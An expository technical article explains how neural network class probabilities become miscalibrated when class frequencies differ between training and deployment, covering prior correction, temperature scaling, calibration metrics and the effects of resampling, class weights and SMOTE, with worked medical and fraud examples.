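# Calibration of neural network class probabilities when class frequencies differ between training and deployment

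## What a softmax probability estimates and what calibration means

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and outputs a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". These probabilities depend on both the image and how common each class was in the training data. A hospital where pneumonia is rarer than it was in the training data will therefore get pneumonia probabilities that are too high, even if the network has learned everything it can from the images. There are several definitions of a correct probability, and whether anyone notices the error depends partly on which one they check.

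### Logits, cross-entropy and the posterior

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them.

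Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average, over training examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class. With the natural logarithm, the loss on an example is 0.11 nats if the correct class was assigned a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 nats if it was assigned 0.1. Log loss is the same quantity used as a score on test data.

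The class prior p(y) is the share of each class in a population. The posterior p(y|x) is the probability of each class given the input x. Bayes' rule relates them as p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class.

Now fix one input. Let q be the true posterior there and s the network's output. Among many cases with this same input, a share qₖ belongs to class k and each of those costs −log sₖ. The expected loss therefore splits into two sums:

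−Σₖ qₖ log sₖ = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ + Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / sₖ)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of q, which does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to s, which measures how far s is from q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the expected loss is lowest when, for every input, the output equals the posterior in the population that supplied the training examples.

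*Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) gives short proofs of this result for cross-entropy and squared error. The result requires enough training data, a complex enough network, and training classes sampled with the correct prior probabilities. The third condition fails when class frequencies differ between training and deployment. Because p(y) is a factor in Bayes' rule, every output of a network that reaches the minimum loss depends on the training prior.

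A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a finding appears on the X-rays of 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. In a training set that is half sick and half healthy, 80% of the people with the finding are sick, and a perfectly trained network outputs 0.8 for them. For people without the finding it outputs 0.2. Now take 10,000 people of whom 1% have the disease. Eighty sick people and 1,980 healthy people have the finding, so the true probability is 80/2,060, or 3.9%. The network still outputs 0.8. (Reweighting each class by its new share over its old one, and renormalising, gives the 3.9%.)

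### Label shift and its neighbours

In the example, the frequency of the disease changed but its appearance on an X-ray did not. This is called label shift. The class prior p(y) differs between the source population, where the model was trained, and the target population, where people use it, while p(x|y) stays the same. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) links this assumption to problems in which the class causes the input. For example, diseases cause symptoms, and a pandemic raises the probability that a patient with given symptoms has the disease without changing which symptoms the disease causes.

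Covariate shift is the reverse assumption, that the distribution of inputs p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. It suits problems where the input causes the class. For example, a model that predicts lung disease from age and smoking history might be moved to a town with older residents. Each combination of age and smoking history carries the same risk as before, so the model's probabilities remain correct. The town still has more lung disease, because more of its people are at high risk. Class frequencies can therefore change without label shift, and adjusting this model for the higher prevalence would make its correct probabilities wrong.

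The third case is a change in the relation between input and class that a change in the priors cannot explain. If a hospital adopts a wider definition of pneumonia, for example, the same X-ray may get a different label. Label shift also changes the posterior p(y|x), but anyone who knows the old and new priors can calculate that change with Bayes' rule. After a change of definition, the old model and the new class frequencies are not enough to calculate the new posterior.

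Real cases do not always fit neatly into one type of shift. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, list fraud detection as an example of changing class distributions. It fits label shift if fraud becomes more or less common, but not if fraudsters change their methods, since p(x|y) then changes for the fraud class. Researchers also disagree about which shift a given set-up involves. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, discusses a method for models trained on nearly balanced classes and then used where a few classes dominate. Its designers called this covariate shift, but Moreo thinks label shift is the better description, since only the priors have changed. The two are easy to confuse because p(x) changes in both. Unlabelled inputs from the target population are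 not enough on their own to tell which shift has occurred. As Garg and colleagues point out, several assumptions may fit the same observations and call for different remedies.

### Three notions of calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If ten inputs each get a probability of 0.7 for the predicted class, seven of the ten predictions should be correct. With more than two classes, one has to decide which probabilities to check, and the literature has settled on three answers:

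- Top-class calibration covers only the highest probability. Among inputs where that probability is c, a share c of the predictions is correct.
- Class-by-class calibration covers each class separately. Among inputs where class k gets probability c, a share c belongs to class k, and this holds for every k and c.
- Canonical calibration covers the whole vector. Among inputs that get the same vector s, the classes occur with exactly the frequencies in s.

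Canonical calibration implies the other two. The converse fails, as Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, show with a model that outputs six vectors equally often. Each row below is one of the six, with the true frequency of each class in brackets after the model's probability:

| First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|
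| 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.1 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The top probability is always 0.6, and the predicted class is correct 60% of the time on average. The probabilities are also calibrated when each class is checked separately. For example, the two rows that give the first class 0.1 have true frequencies of 0.2 and 0.0, which average to 0.1. None of the six predicted vectors matches the true frequencies in its row, but the errors cancel because both checks average over rows.

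The difference matters when the less likely classes call for different actions. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car whose classifier gives 0.9 to "no creature" and 0.1 to either "person" or "animal". Checking only the top class does not distinguish these two outputs.

Class-by-class calibration does not guarantee top-class calibration either. In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) construct 40 cases where each class is calibrated on its own, yet predictions with confidence 0.4 are correct only 35% of the time.

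Even with only two classes, a network can have top-class calibration without satisfying the other two notions, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues describe all three as equivalent in that case. The X-ray network is a counterexample. Its top probability is always 0.8, for "sick" when the finding is present and for "healthy" when it is absent. It is right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, so its accuracy is 80% at any prevalence. Its top-class calibration is therefore perfect in the population where 1% are sick, although the true probability of disease behind an output of 0.8 for "sick" is 3.9%. It fails the class-by-class check because its probability of disease averages 32% over that population, and passing would require an average of 1%.

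### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

Exact agreement at every value of c is impossible to test with finite data, because few inputs share exactly the same probability. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of rain forecasts from 1920 in which 15 forecasts fell between 40% and 49%; rain followed 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over all bins:

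ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of test examples, Bₘ is the set of examples whose top probability falls in bin m, acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is the average top probability there. In this standard form ECE measures top-class calibration only. It is zero for the X-ray network at every prevalence. (Its value on real data also depends on the number of bins and examples.)

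*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made ECE the common measure of calibration. The image and text classifiers it tested mostly had ECE values between 4% and 10%, and were typically overconfident. The proof that cross-entropy training aims at the posterior concerns the expected loss over a population, but a network is trained on a finite sample. Once it classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can lower the training loss further by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. In one of the paper's training runs, on a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss rose.

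Overconfidence is common in neural networks but not universal. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites evidence that recent models, especially those that do not use convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

To correct miscalibration, Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above give a top probability of 0.51 instead of 0.67. T above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together, and T below 1 spreads them apart. One chooses T by minimising log loss on labelled examples held out from training. On a 110-layer network for the same 100-class photographs, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

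Mattei and Loureiro (2026) report in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is still the most popular method for calibrating classifiers. They also show that it is easy to fit because the log loss is convex in the inverse temperature 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the held-out set contains at least one misclassified example. If there are none, which is a risk with small held-out sets, the best T shrinks to zero and the probabilities become fully certain.

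Dividing the logits by T never changes their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. This is desirable when the network is only overconfident, but it rules out any correction that has to favour one class over another. Suppose we fit T for the X-ray network on labelled patients from the population with 1% prevalence. Accuracy and confidence are both 80%, so the best T is exactly 1 and the outputs do not change. The right prediction for everyone in that population is "healthy", but no temperature can make the network predict this. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) adds a constant for each class to the scaled logits, which can shift probability between classes.

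### Why calibration falls short of the posterior

Even canonical calibration is a much weaker property than equality with the posterior. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that, for any function h of the input, a model that outputs the class frequencies among inputs with the same value of h is calibrated. If h keeps all the information in the input, the model outputs the posterior. If h is constant, the model outputs the class prior for every input. In the training population, where half the patients are sick, the constant-h model gives everyone a 50% chance of disease. It is canonically calibrated and has an ECE of zero, but it can't distinguish patients whose true probability of disease is 80% from those whose true probability is 20%.

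A calibrated model's probabilities can also differ from the true posteriors in less obvious ways. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) describe a calibrated cancer model that gives a group of people a risk of 0.6. Sixty per cent of them have cancer, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which 20% do. They found that papers often mistake the outputs of a calibrated model for true posteriors. Zhang and colleagues still make this mistake when they define "complete calibration" as equality with the true posterior.

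The gap has an exact expression. Let q be the true posterior, s the model's output and c the actual class frequencies among inputs that share the output s. Averaged over inputs,

KL(q‖s) = KL(c‖s) + KL(q‖c)

The left side is the posterior error. The first term on the right is the calibration loss, which disappears if one replaces each s with its c. The second is the grouping loss, which arises because the model gives the same output to inputs with different posteriors, so remapping the outputs cannot remove it.

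Silva Filho and colleagues work through ten cases with known posteriors, in which the model has a log loss of 1.12 nats. The true posterior would still have a loss of 0.64, since the classes are partly random given the inputs, so the model's posterior error is 0.48. Perfect recalibration removes 0.29 of that error. The other 0.19 is grouping loss, which arises because the model gives six cases the same output, although two of them have a posterior of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and four have (0, 0.5, 0.5).

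Log loss alone does not show how large each of these parts is. The X-ray network has a log loss of 0.50 nats both in the population where half the people are sick and in the one where 1% are. No model could do better in the first population, but the true posterior would have a loss of only 0.05 nats in the second. Nearly all of the network's loss there is therefore error, but we need the true posterior to know this.

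## How a change in class frequencies distorts the probabilities

Under label shift, the true posterior in the target population follows from the source posterior and the two class priors. Let pₛ stand for probabilities in the source population and pₜ for probabilities in the target population. Bayes' rule holds in each:

pₛ(y|x) = pₛ(x|y) pₛ(y) / pₛ(x)

pₜ(y|x) = pₜ(x|y) pₜ(y) / pₜ(x)

Label shift means that pₜ(x|y) equals pₛ(x|y). Solving the first equation for pₛ(x|y) and putting the result into the second gives

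pₜ(y|x) = pₛ(y|x) · [pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)] · [pₛ(x) / pₜ(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

pₜ(y|x) = w(y) pₛ(y|x) / Σₖ w(k) pₛ(k|x), where w(y) = pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)

This is the prior correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) give this derivation in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* and describe the formula as already well known. It is convenient because it doesn't require modeling p(x|y), which for images is much harder than training a classifier. The ratio w(y) is still standard, and Zhang and colleagues note that it can also be used to weight the training examples if one prefers to retrain.

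The formula describes true probabilities, as Elkan (2001) stresses for the two-class case in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It doesn't depend on how those probabilities are estimated. If a network's estimate of the source posterior is wrong, the corrected estimate of the target posterior will generally be wrong too.

If a class never occurs in the source population, w(y) is undefined because it requires division by zero. If the class does occur but the network gives it a probability of exactly zero for some input, the corrected probability is also zero, because the correction only multiplies the original. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports this second problem in one system, which gave some correct labels zero probability.

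### From 50% to 1%

Suppose half the patients in the training set were sick and 1% of the patients at the hospital are. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for "sick" and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for "healthy". If the network's probability of disease is p and the prevalence at the hospital is π, the prior correction for a balanced training set simplifies to

p′ = πp / [πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)]

It is easier to see what this does in terms of odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The correction multiplies the odds by 0.02/1.98, or 1/99, whatever the input:

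| Stated probability | Stated odds | Odds at 1% prevalence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 10.1 | 0.91 |

A stated probability of 0.50 means that the image gives no evidence either way, so the correct probability is the prevalence. About one in twelve patients with a stated probability of 0.90 has the disease, as do half of those with a stated probability of 0.99.

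The ratio of the predicted probability to the correct one is largest at the top of the table, where the predicted probabilities are small. A prediction of 0.10 is 89 times the correct value, while a prediction of 0.99 is only about twice the correct value. The difference between the predicted and correct probabilities is largest at a prediction of 0.91, where the correct value is 0.09.

### A constant on each logit

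Softmax turns a sum of logits into a product of probabilities, so multiplying class k's probability by w(k) is the same as adding a constant to its logit:

zₖ′ = zₖ + log w(k)

The constant depends on the class but not on the input. In the hospital case it is −3.91 for "sick" and +0.68 for "healthy". The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so subtracting 4.60, the logarithm of 99, from the logit for "sick" alone has the same effect.

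With more than two classes, the correction can change their ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the example of species recognition, where a species looks the same everywhere but its incidence varies with place and season. A network trained on three equally common species might give a photograph logits of 2, 1 and 0, and so probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a site where the species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of sightings, the constants added to the logits are −1.20, −0.11 and +0.59. The corrected probabilities are 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, so the second species is now the most likely.

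Temperature scaling cannot change which class ranks highest, because dividing every logit by T keeps their order. Even when the order does not need to change, no single temperature corrects every input. In the two-class case, the difference between the logits is the log-odds. Prior correction adds a constant to the log-odds, here −4.60, while temperature scaling multiplies them by 1/T. Many inputs therefore cannot be corrected at any temperature, and the others need different temperatures. A predicted probability of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, which should become −4.60 but stay zero at every temperature. A prediction of 0.90 has log-odds of +2.20, which should become −2.40, but no positive T can change the sign. A prediction of 0.999 can be corrected with T = 3.0, while 0.9999 needs T = 2.0.

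Bias-corrected temperature scaling includes the prior correction as a special case, with T = 1 and log w(k) as the constant for class k. The constants can be useful even without a shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) fitted several calibration methods on small photographs in ten classes and compared each class's average probability with its true share, using test images from the same distribution as the images used for fitting. Temperature scaling left some classes with too much probability on average and others with too little. The methods with a constant per class made this error significantly smaller.

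### The decision boundary

Changing the probabilities also changes the best decision for some inputs. Suppose the input is a single measurement x, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +1 among the sick and −1 among the healthy. The logarithm of p(x|sick)/p(x|healthy) is then 2x. With equal priors, the log-odds of disease are also 2x, so disease is the more likely class when x is above 0. At 1% prevalence, the log-odds are 2x − 4.60, and the boundary moves to x = 2.30.

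The old boundary misclassifies 15.9% of each group, and hence 15.9% of patients at any prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the new boundary misclassifies only 0.95% of patients, which is barely better than the 1% error from calling everyone healthy. It finds fewer than one in ten of the sick because the measurement is rarely informative enough to overcome such a low prior.

Whether a hospital should use the new boundary depends on what the errors cost. Elkan shows that, if correct decisions cost nothing, one should act as if the patient is sick when the probability of disease exceeds

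cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 0.01, and at 1% prevalence the boundary returns to x = 0. So a hospital that leaves the network's outputs uncorrected and acts on any above 0.5 is treating missed cases as 99 times as bad as false alarms, probably without knowing it. With corrected probabilities, it could choose this ratio deliberately.

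*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses a similar pair of normal distributions to show that a perfect source posterior is miscalibrated after a shift. The two classes are equally common in the source population, but one makes up 80% of the target population. The paper examines inputs for which the source posterior of that class is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the target population, most of these inputs belong to that class, whereas only about half would if the posterior were still calibrated. By the prior correction, the true probability of the class is 0.73 where the model outputs 0.4, and 0.86 where it outputs 0.6.

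Accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of error. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, weighted by the class priors, and label shift doesn't change the accuracy within a class. If a network recognises both classes about equally well, its overall accuracy hardly changes even when the priors change a lot. Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on 500 cases from each of two artificial classes, with 20 measurements per case, and tested them on sets in which one class made up from 10% to 90% of the cases. The uncorrected accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4%. Correcting with the true priors still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when that class made up 10% of cases, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%.

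### The size of the damage

How wrong is a network that has learned the source posterior perfectly and goes into use uncorrected? Its posterior error has an exact formula, which comes from the chain rule for KL divergence. The chain rule splits the KL between two distributions of pairs (x, y) into the KL for one variable plus the average KL for the other variable given the first. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* has a short proof. One can start with either variable, so there are two ways to split the same quantity:

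KL(pₜ(x,y) ‖ pₛ(x,y)) = KL(pₜ(y) ‖ pₛ(y)) + average KL(pₜ(x|y) ‖ pₛ(x|y))

KL(pₜ(x,y) ‖ pₛ(x,y)) = KL(pₜ(x) ‖ pₛ(x)) + average KL(pₜ(y|x) ‖ pₛ(y|x))

Both averages are over the target population. Under label shift the distributions within each class are identical, so the average in the first line is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

average KL(pₜ(y|x) ‖ pₛ(y|x)) = KL(pₜ(y) ‖ pₛ(y)) − KL(pₜ(x) ‖ pₛ(x))

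The left side is the network's posterior error, which is also the amount by which its log loss exceeds the lowest possible. It equals the KL divergence between the class priors in deployment and training, minus the KL divergence between the input distributions.

*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) uses the chain rule to prove a more general result that does not assume label shift. For any model, the training error and test error together cannot be smaller than a certain multiple of the change in p(y|x). So a flexible network that fits the training population perfectly must be wrong in the test population whenever p(y|x) differs. More data from the training population would not help, because the network would still learn that population's p(y|x). Label shift is a special case where an exact figure can replace the lower bound.

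Since no KL divergence is negative, the damage is never larger than the KL between the priors, which is 0.637 nats for a move from 50% to 1%. (*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) also uses a KL between class priors, to grade the strength of class imbalance in its image experiments.) The damage reaches this limit when the inputs carry no information about the class, because the distribution of inputs is then the same in both populations and the KL subtracted for the inputs is zero. If the classes do not overlap, each input determines its class, so the KL between the input distributions equals the KL between the priors and the damage is zero.

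The X-ray finding lies between these extremes. It is present in 80% of the sick and absent in 80% of the healthy, and one can vary this share to see how the damage shrinks as the finding becomes more reliable. The network is trained on balanced classes and used at 1% prevalence:

| Share of each group the finding gets right | KL between inputs (nats) | Posterior error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.637 |
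| 80% | 0.185 | 0.453 |
| 95% | 0.469 | 0.168 |
| 99% | 0.596 | 0.041 |
| 99.9% | 0.633 | 0.004 |
| 100% | 0.637 | 0 |

The average error can be small even when the errors for some patients are large. In the 99% row, the network is right 99% of the time at every prevalence, and its average posterior error is only 0.041 nats. But for the roughly 2% of patients who have the finding, the network gives a 0.99 probability of disease when the true probability is 0.50.

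A network can have the highest accuracy possible even when these probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose X-rays leave no doubt for 96% of the sick and 94% of the healthy, and the other 4% and 6% share a blurred pattern. In balanced training data, patients with the blurred pattern have a 0.4 probability of disease, so the network predicts "healthy" for them and is right for 98% of patients overall. At 1% prevalence, its accuracy rises to 99.96%, the highest possible with these images. The true probability of disease for patients with the blurred pattern is now 0.007, but the network still outputs 0.4, which is 60 times too high. The error averages 0.47 nats for these patients and 0.028 nats over everyone, because they are 6% of the total. Accurate probabilities probably matter most for these patients, since the image alone is not enough to diagnose them.

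Podkopaev and Ramdas make a similar point about prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. They expect a shift in the priors to do little harm to these sets if the classes are almost perfectly separable. Results from Saerens and colleagues on three medical data sets are consistent with this. They trained networks on 50 cases of each class and tested them on data where one class made up 20%. Correcting with the true priors added 1.3 percentage points to accuracy on breast cancer data, where uncorrected accuracy was already 91.3%. It added about 11 points on diabetes and liver data, where uncorrected accuracy was 67.4% and 68.0%. These results are only indirect evidence about the probabilities, because they measure accuracy and the networks had very little training data.

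The direction of the change also matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. For a network trained at 1% prevalence and used where half the patients are sick, the limit on the increase in log loss is 1.61 nats instead of 0.637. With the original 80% finding, the actual increase is 1.40 nats, about three times the increase in the other direction. The network gives patients with the finding a 3.9% chance of disease when 80% of them are sick, and log loss rises steeply when common outcomes are given low probabilities. The network's log loss is 1.90 nats, compared with 0.69 if it gave every patient a 50% chance.

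### A model with two scores

The argument so far assumes that the network outputs the exact source posterior, which real networks do not. Calibration in the source population is enough for a version of the same argument. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the prior correction also holds for the class frequencies within a bin of scores. Because the score is a function of the input, its distribution within each class stays the same if the distribution of inputs within each class does. The derivation from Bayes' rule then still holds with the score in place of x.

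The correction requires canonical calibration. It turns probabilities calibrated in the source population into probabilities calibrated in the target population. It does not turn them into exact posteriors, because inputs that share a score may still have different posteriors.

The KL identity also holds with the distribution of scores in place of the distribution of inputs. Reducing inputs to scores cannot increase the KL between the two populations (the data-processing inequality). This KL is subtracted from the KL between the priors, so a calibrated model that discards information has at least as much calibration loss from a given shift as one that keeps it all. A model that predicts the source prior for every input has the largest loss, because its scores are the same in both populations.

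Suppose half the source cases are positive and a calibrated model outputs only 0.8 or 0.2 as the probability of the positive class. The X-ray network is one such model, but each score could also cover many different kinds of input. The outputs must average 0.5, so half of the source cases get each score. Therefore, 80% of positives and 20% of negatives get the high score.

Now let the share of positives fall to 10%. Of 1,000 target cases, 100 are positive, and 80 of them get the high score. Of the 900 negatives, 180 get it. The high score therefore goes to 260 cases, or 26%, of which 80 are positive. The low score goes to 740 cases, of which 20 are positive:

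| Model's probability | Share of target cases | True probability given the score | Gap | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.308 | 0.492 | 0.566 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.027 | 0.173 | 0.136 |

Weighting the gaps by the shares gives an ECE of 0.256 for the positive class. Because both scores are too high, this equals the average predicted probability, 0.356, minus the true share of positives, 0.1. The standard ECE, which uses only the top class's probability, is zero, as it was for the X-ray network.

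Weighting the KL column in the same way gives an excess log loss of 0.248 nats. The identity gives the same number without the posteriors, by subtracting the KL between the score distributions (0.120 nats) from the KL between the priors (0.368 nats). The uncorrected model has a log loss of 0.500 nats, and the corrected probabilities of 0.308 and 0.027 would reduce it to 0.252. Both corrected probabilities are below one half, so the model predicts "negative" for every case after correction, and accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

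## What resampling, class weights and synthetic examples do to the probabilities

Developers often create a difference in class frequencies themselves. If only 1% of cases are positive, a model can reach 99% accuracy by calling everything negative, and developers commonly rebalance the training data to prevent this. They can drop examples of the common class (undersampling), duplicate examples of the rare one (oversampling), give the rare class more weight in the loss, or generate new examples of it. The class frequencies in deployment stay the same, so the model's probabilities reflect the rebalanced frequencies instead of the actual ones.

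### Dropping and duplicating examples

Suppose a developer keeps every positive example and keeps each negative one with probability β. Let p be the true probability of the positive class for some input in the original data. All the positives with this input stay, but only a share β of the negatives do, so the probability in the undersampled data is

pₛ = p / [p + β(1 − p)]

A network trained on these data aims at pₛ. Solving for p gives the repair:

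p = βpₛ / [βpₛ + (1 − pₛ)]

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derive both formulas in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* A companion paper by Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, is about the effect on calibration.

For example, a bank has 100,000 card transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It keeps all the frauds and one in 20 of the genuine transactions, so β is 0.05 and the training set has 5,950 transactions, 16.8% of them frauds. The network gives a new transaction a 0.6 probability of fraud. If that probability is right for the training set, the set has 40 genuine transactions like this one for every 60 frauds. Those 40 stand for 800 in the original data, so the probability of fraud is 60/860, or 0.07. The formula gives the same answer, 0.03/(0.03 + 0.4) = 0.07.

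This is the prior correction from the previous section, written in terms of β, and it adds log β, here −3.0, to the log-odds. It restores the class frequencies of the original data, so the bank would need a further correction to use the model somewhere with more fraud. The formula holds only if the bank drops genuine transactions at random, because keeping mostly the suspicious-looking ones would change p(x|y) for the genuine class.

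Oversampling positives shifts the probabilities the model learns in the same way as undersampling negatives. Making r copies of each positive example multiplies the odds by r, so dividing the model's odds by r undoes the shift. With a finite training set, the methods differ because undersampling discards data, while oversampling repeats the same few positives many times.

### Class weights

Class weights leave the data alone and multiply the loss on each example by a weight vₖ that depends on its class. For an input with posterior q, the expected loss of an output s is

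−Σₖ vₖ qₖ log sₖ

The products vₖqₖ don't sum to one, but dividing them by their total only rescales the loss. What remains is the ordinary cross-entropy for the distribution

qₖ′ = vₖqₖ / Σⱼ vⱼqⱼ

and the output that minimises it is q′. Weighting a class therefore has the same target as multiplying its number of examples by the weight. To recover q, one divides each output by its class's weight and renormalises.

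Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested this on deep networks. They used 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of them labelled as pneumonia, and trained 121-layer networks with a weight of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 on pneumonia and the rest of the weight on non-pneumonia. At a weight of 0.99, the formula gives an output of 0.67 for an image whose true probability of pneumonia is 0.02. Only the equally weighted networks were calibrated without correction. The other networks' outputs lay close to the curve the formula predicts, and undoing the weights made them calibrated too.

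Caplin and colleagues averaged the outputs of 80 networks for each image, and they think this is why the correction worked so well. Single networks are often overconfident, and dividing by the weights does not reduce that overconfidence.

### Synthetic examples

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new examples of the rare class instead of copying existing ones. It picks a rare-class example and one of its five nearest neighbours in that class, then places a new example at a random point on the line between them. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite the 2002 paper introducing the technique.

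Interpolation changes both the prior and p(x|y) for the rare class. In the previous section's example, a measurement is normally distributed with a mean of +1 among the sick and −1 among the healthy. Suppose the training set has 600 patients, of whom six are sick. A sick patient's five nearest neighbours within that class are then all the other sick patients, so each synthetic patient falls at a random point between two random sick ones. Averaged over possible samples, the variance of the measurement is 2/3 among synthetic patients, compared with 1 among real sick patients.

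After SMOTE has balanced the classes, the density of sick patients is 1.24 times its true value at x = 1 and 0.46 times its true value at x = 3. If a model learns this distribution perfectly, correcting its probabilities back to the 1% prior gives 0.085 at x = 1, where the true probability is 0.069, and 0.65 at x = 3, where the true probability is 0.80. Adding a constant to the log-odds cannot remove both errors, because the first probability is too high and the second is too low.

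With more examples, the neighbours lie closer together and the synthetic points become near-copies of real ones. Intharah and colleagues cite a proof that SMOTE with its default setting tends towards copying as the rare class grows, and derivations showing that the mismatch depends on the number of rare examples, the number of neighbours and the dimension of the data. SMOTE can therefore affect the probabilities much as oversampling does in one data set and quite differently in another.

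### Logistic regression and the medical debate

The argument in medicine over rebalancing largely goes back to simulations by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They studied only logistic regression, in 24 scenarios that varied the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the share of positive cases (1%, 10% or 30%). They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases with the original class frequencies.

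The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that makes the predictions right on average when added to the predicted log-odds. It is negative when the predictions are too high. If balancing the classes changes only the prior, the intercept should equal the log-odds of the original prior, which are −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85 for the three shares (1%, 10% and 30%). The median intercepts after rebalancing were −4.5 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −0.7 or lower. Without rebalancing, they were between −0.05 and 0.03.

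Refitting only the intercept on the original training data brought the medians back to nearly zero, except in one setting, where undersampling had left about 50 cases for a model with 24 predictors. SMOTE also pushed the predictions too far towards 0 and 1, which a new intercept can't fix. None of the methods improved the median AUC, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

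*The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025) extended the simulations to several machine-learning algorithms. It again found overestimated risks, which recalibration did not always correct.

### Networks and trees on real data

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients, once on the original data and once after balancing the classes with each of three methods. Rebalancing changed the AUC little and usually lowered it. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method.

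Most of the models were logistic regressions or tree ensembles, but two were neural networks. One was a feedforward network that predicted diabetes among 253,680 survey respondents, 13.9% of whom had it. The other was TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables that takes the training rows as input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. It predicted raised ketone levels, which were present in 21.6% of 1,768 measurements. The slope in the table is the factor by which one should multiply the predicted log-odds. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

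| Network | Training data | AUC | Brier score | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Original | 0.83 | 0.098 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Feedforward | Oversampled | 0.82 | 0.173 | −1.71 | 0.90 |
| Feedforward | Undersampled | 0.82 | 0.183 | −1.83 | 0.98 |
| Feedforward | SMOTE | 0.80 | 0.160 | −1.47 | 0.62 |
| TabPFN | Original | 0.78 | 0.140 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| TabPFN | Oversampled | 0.75 | 0.171 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
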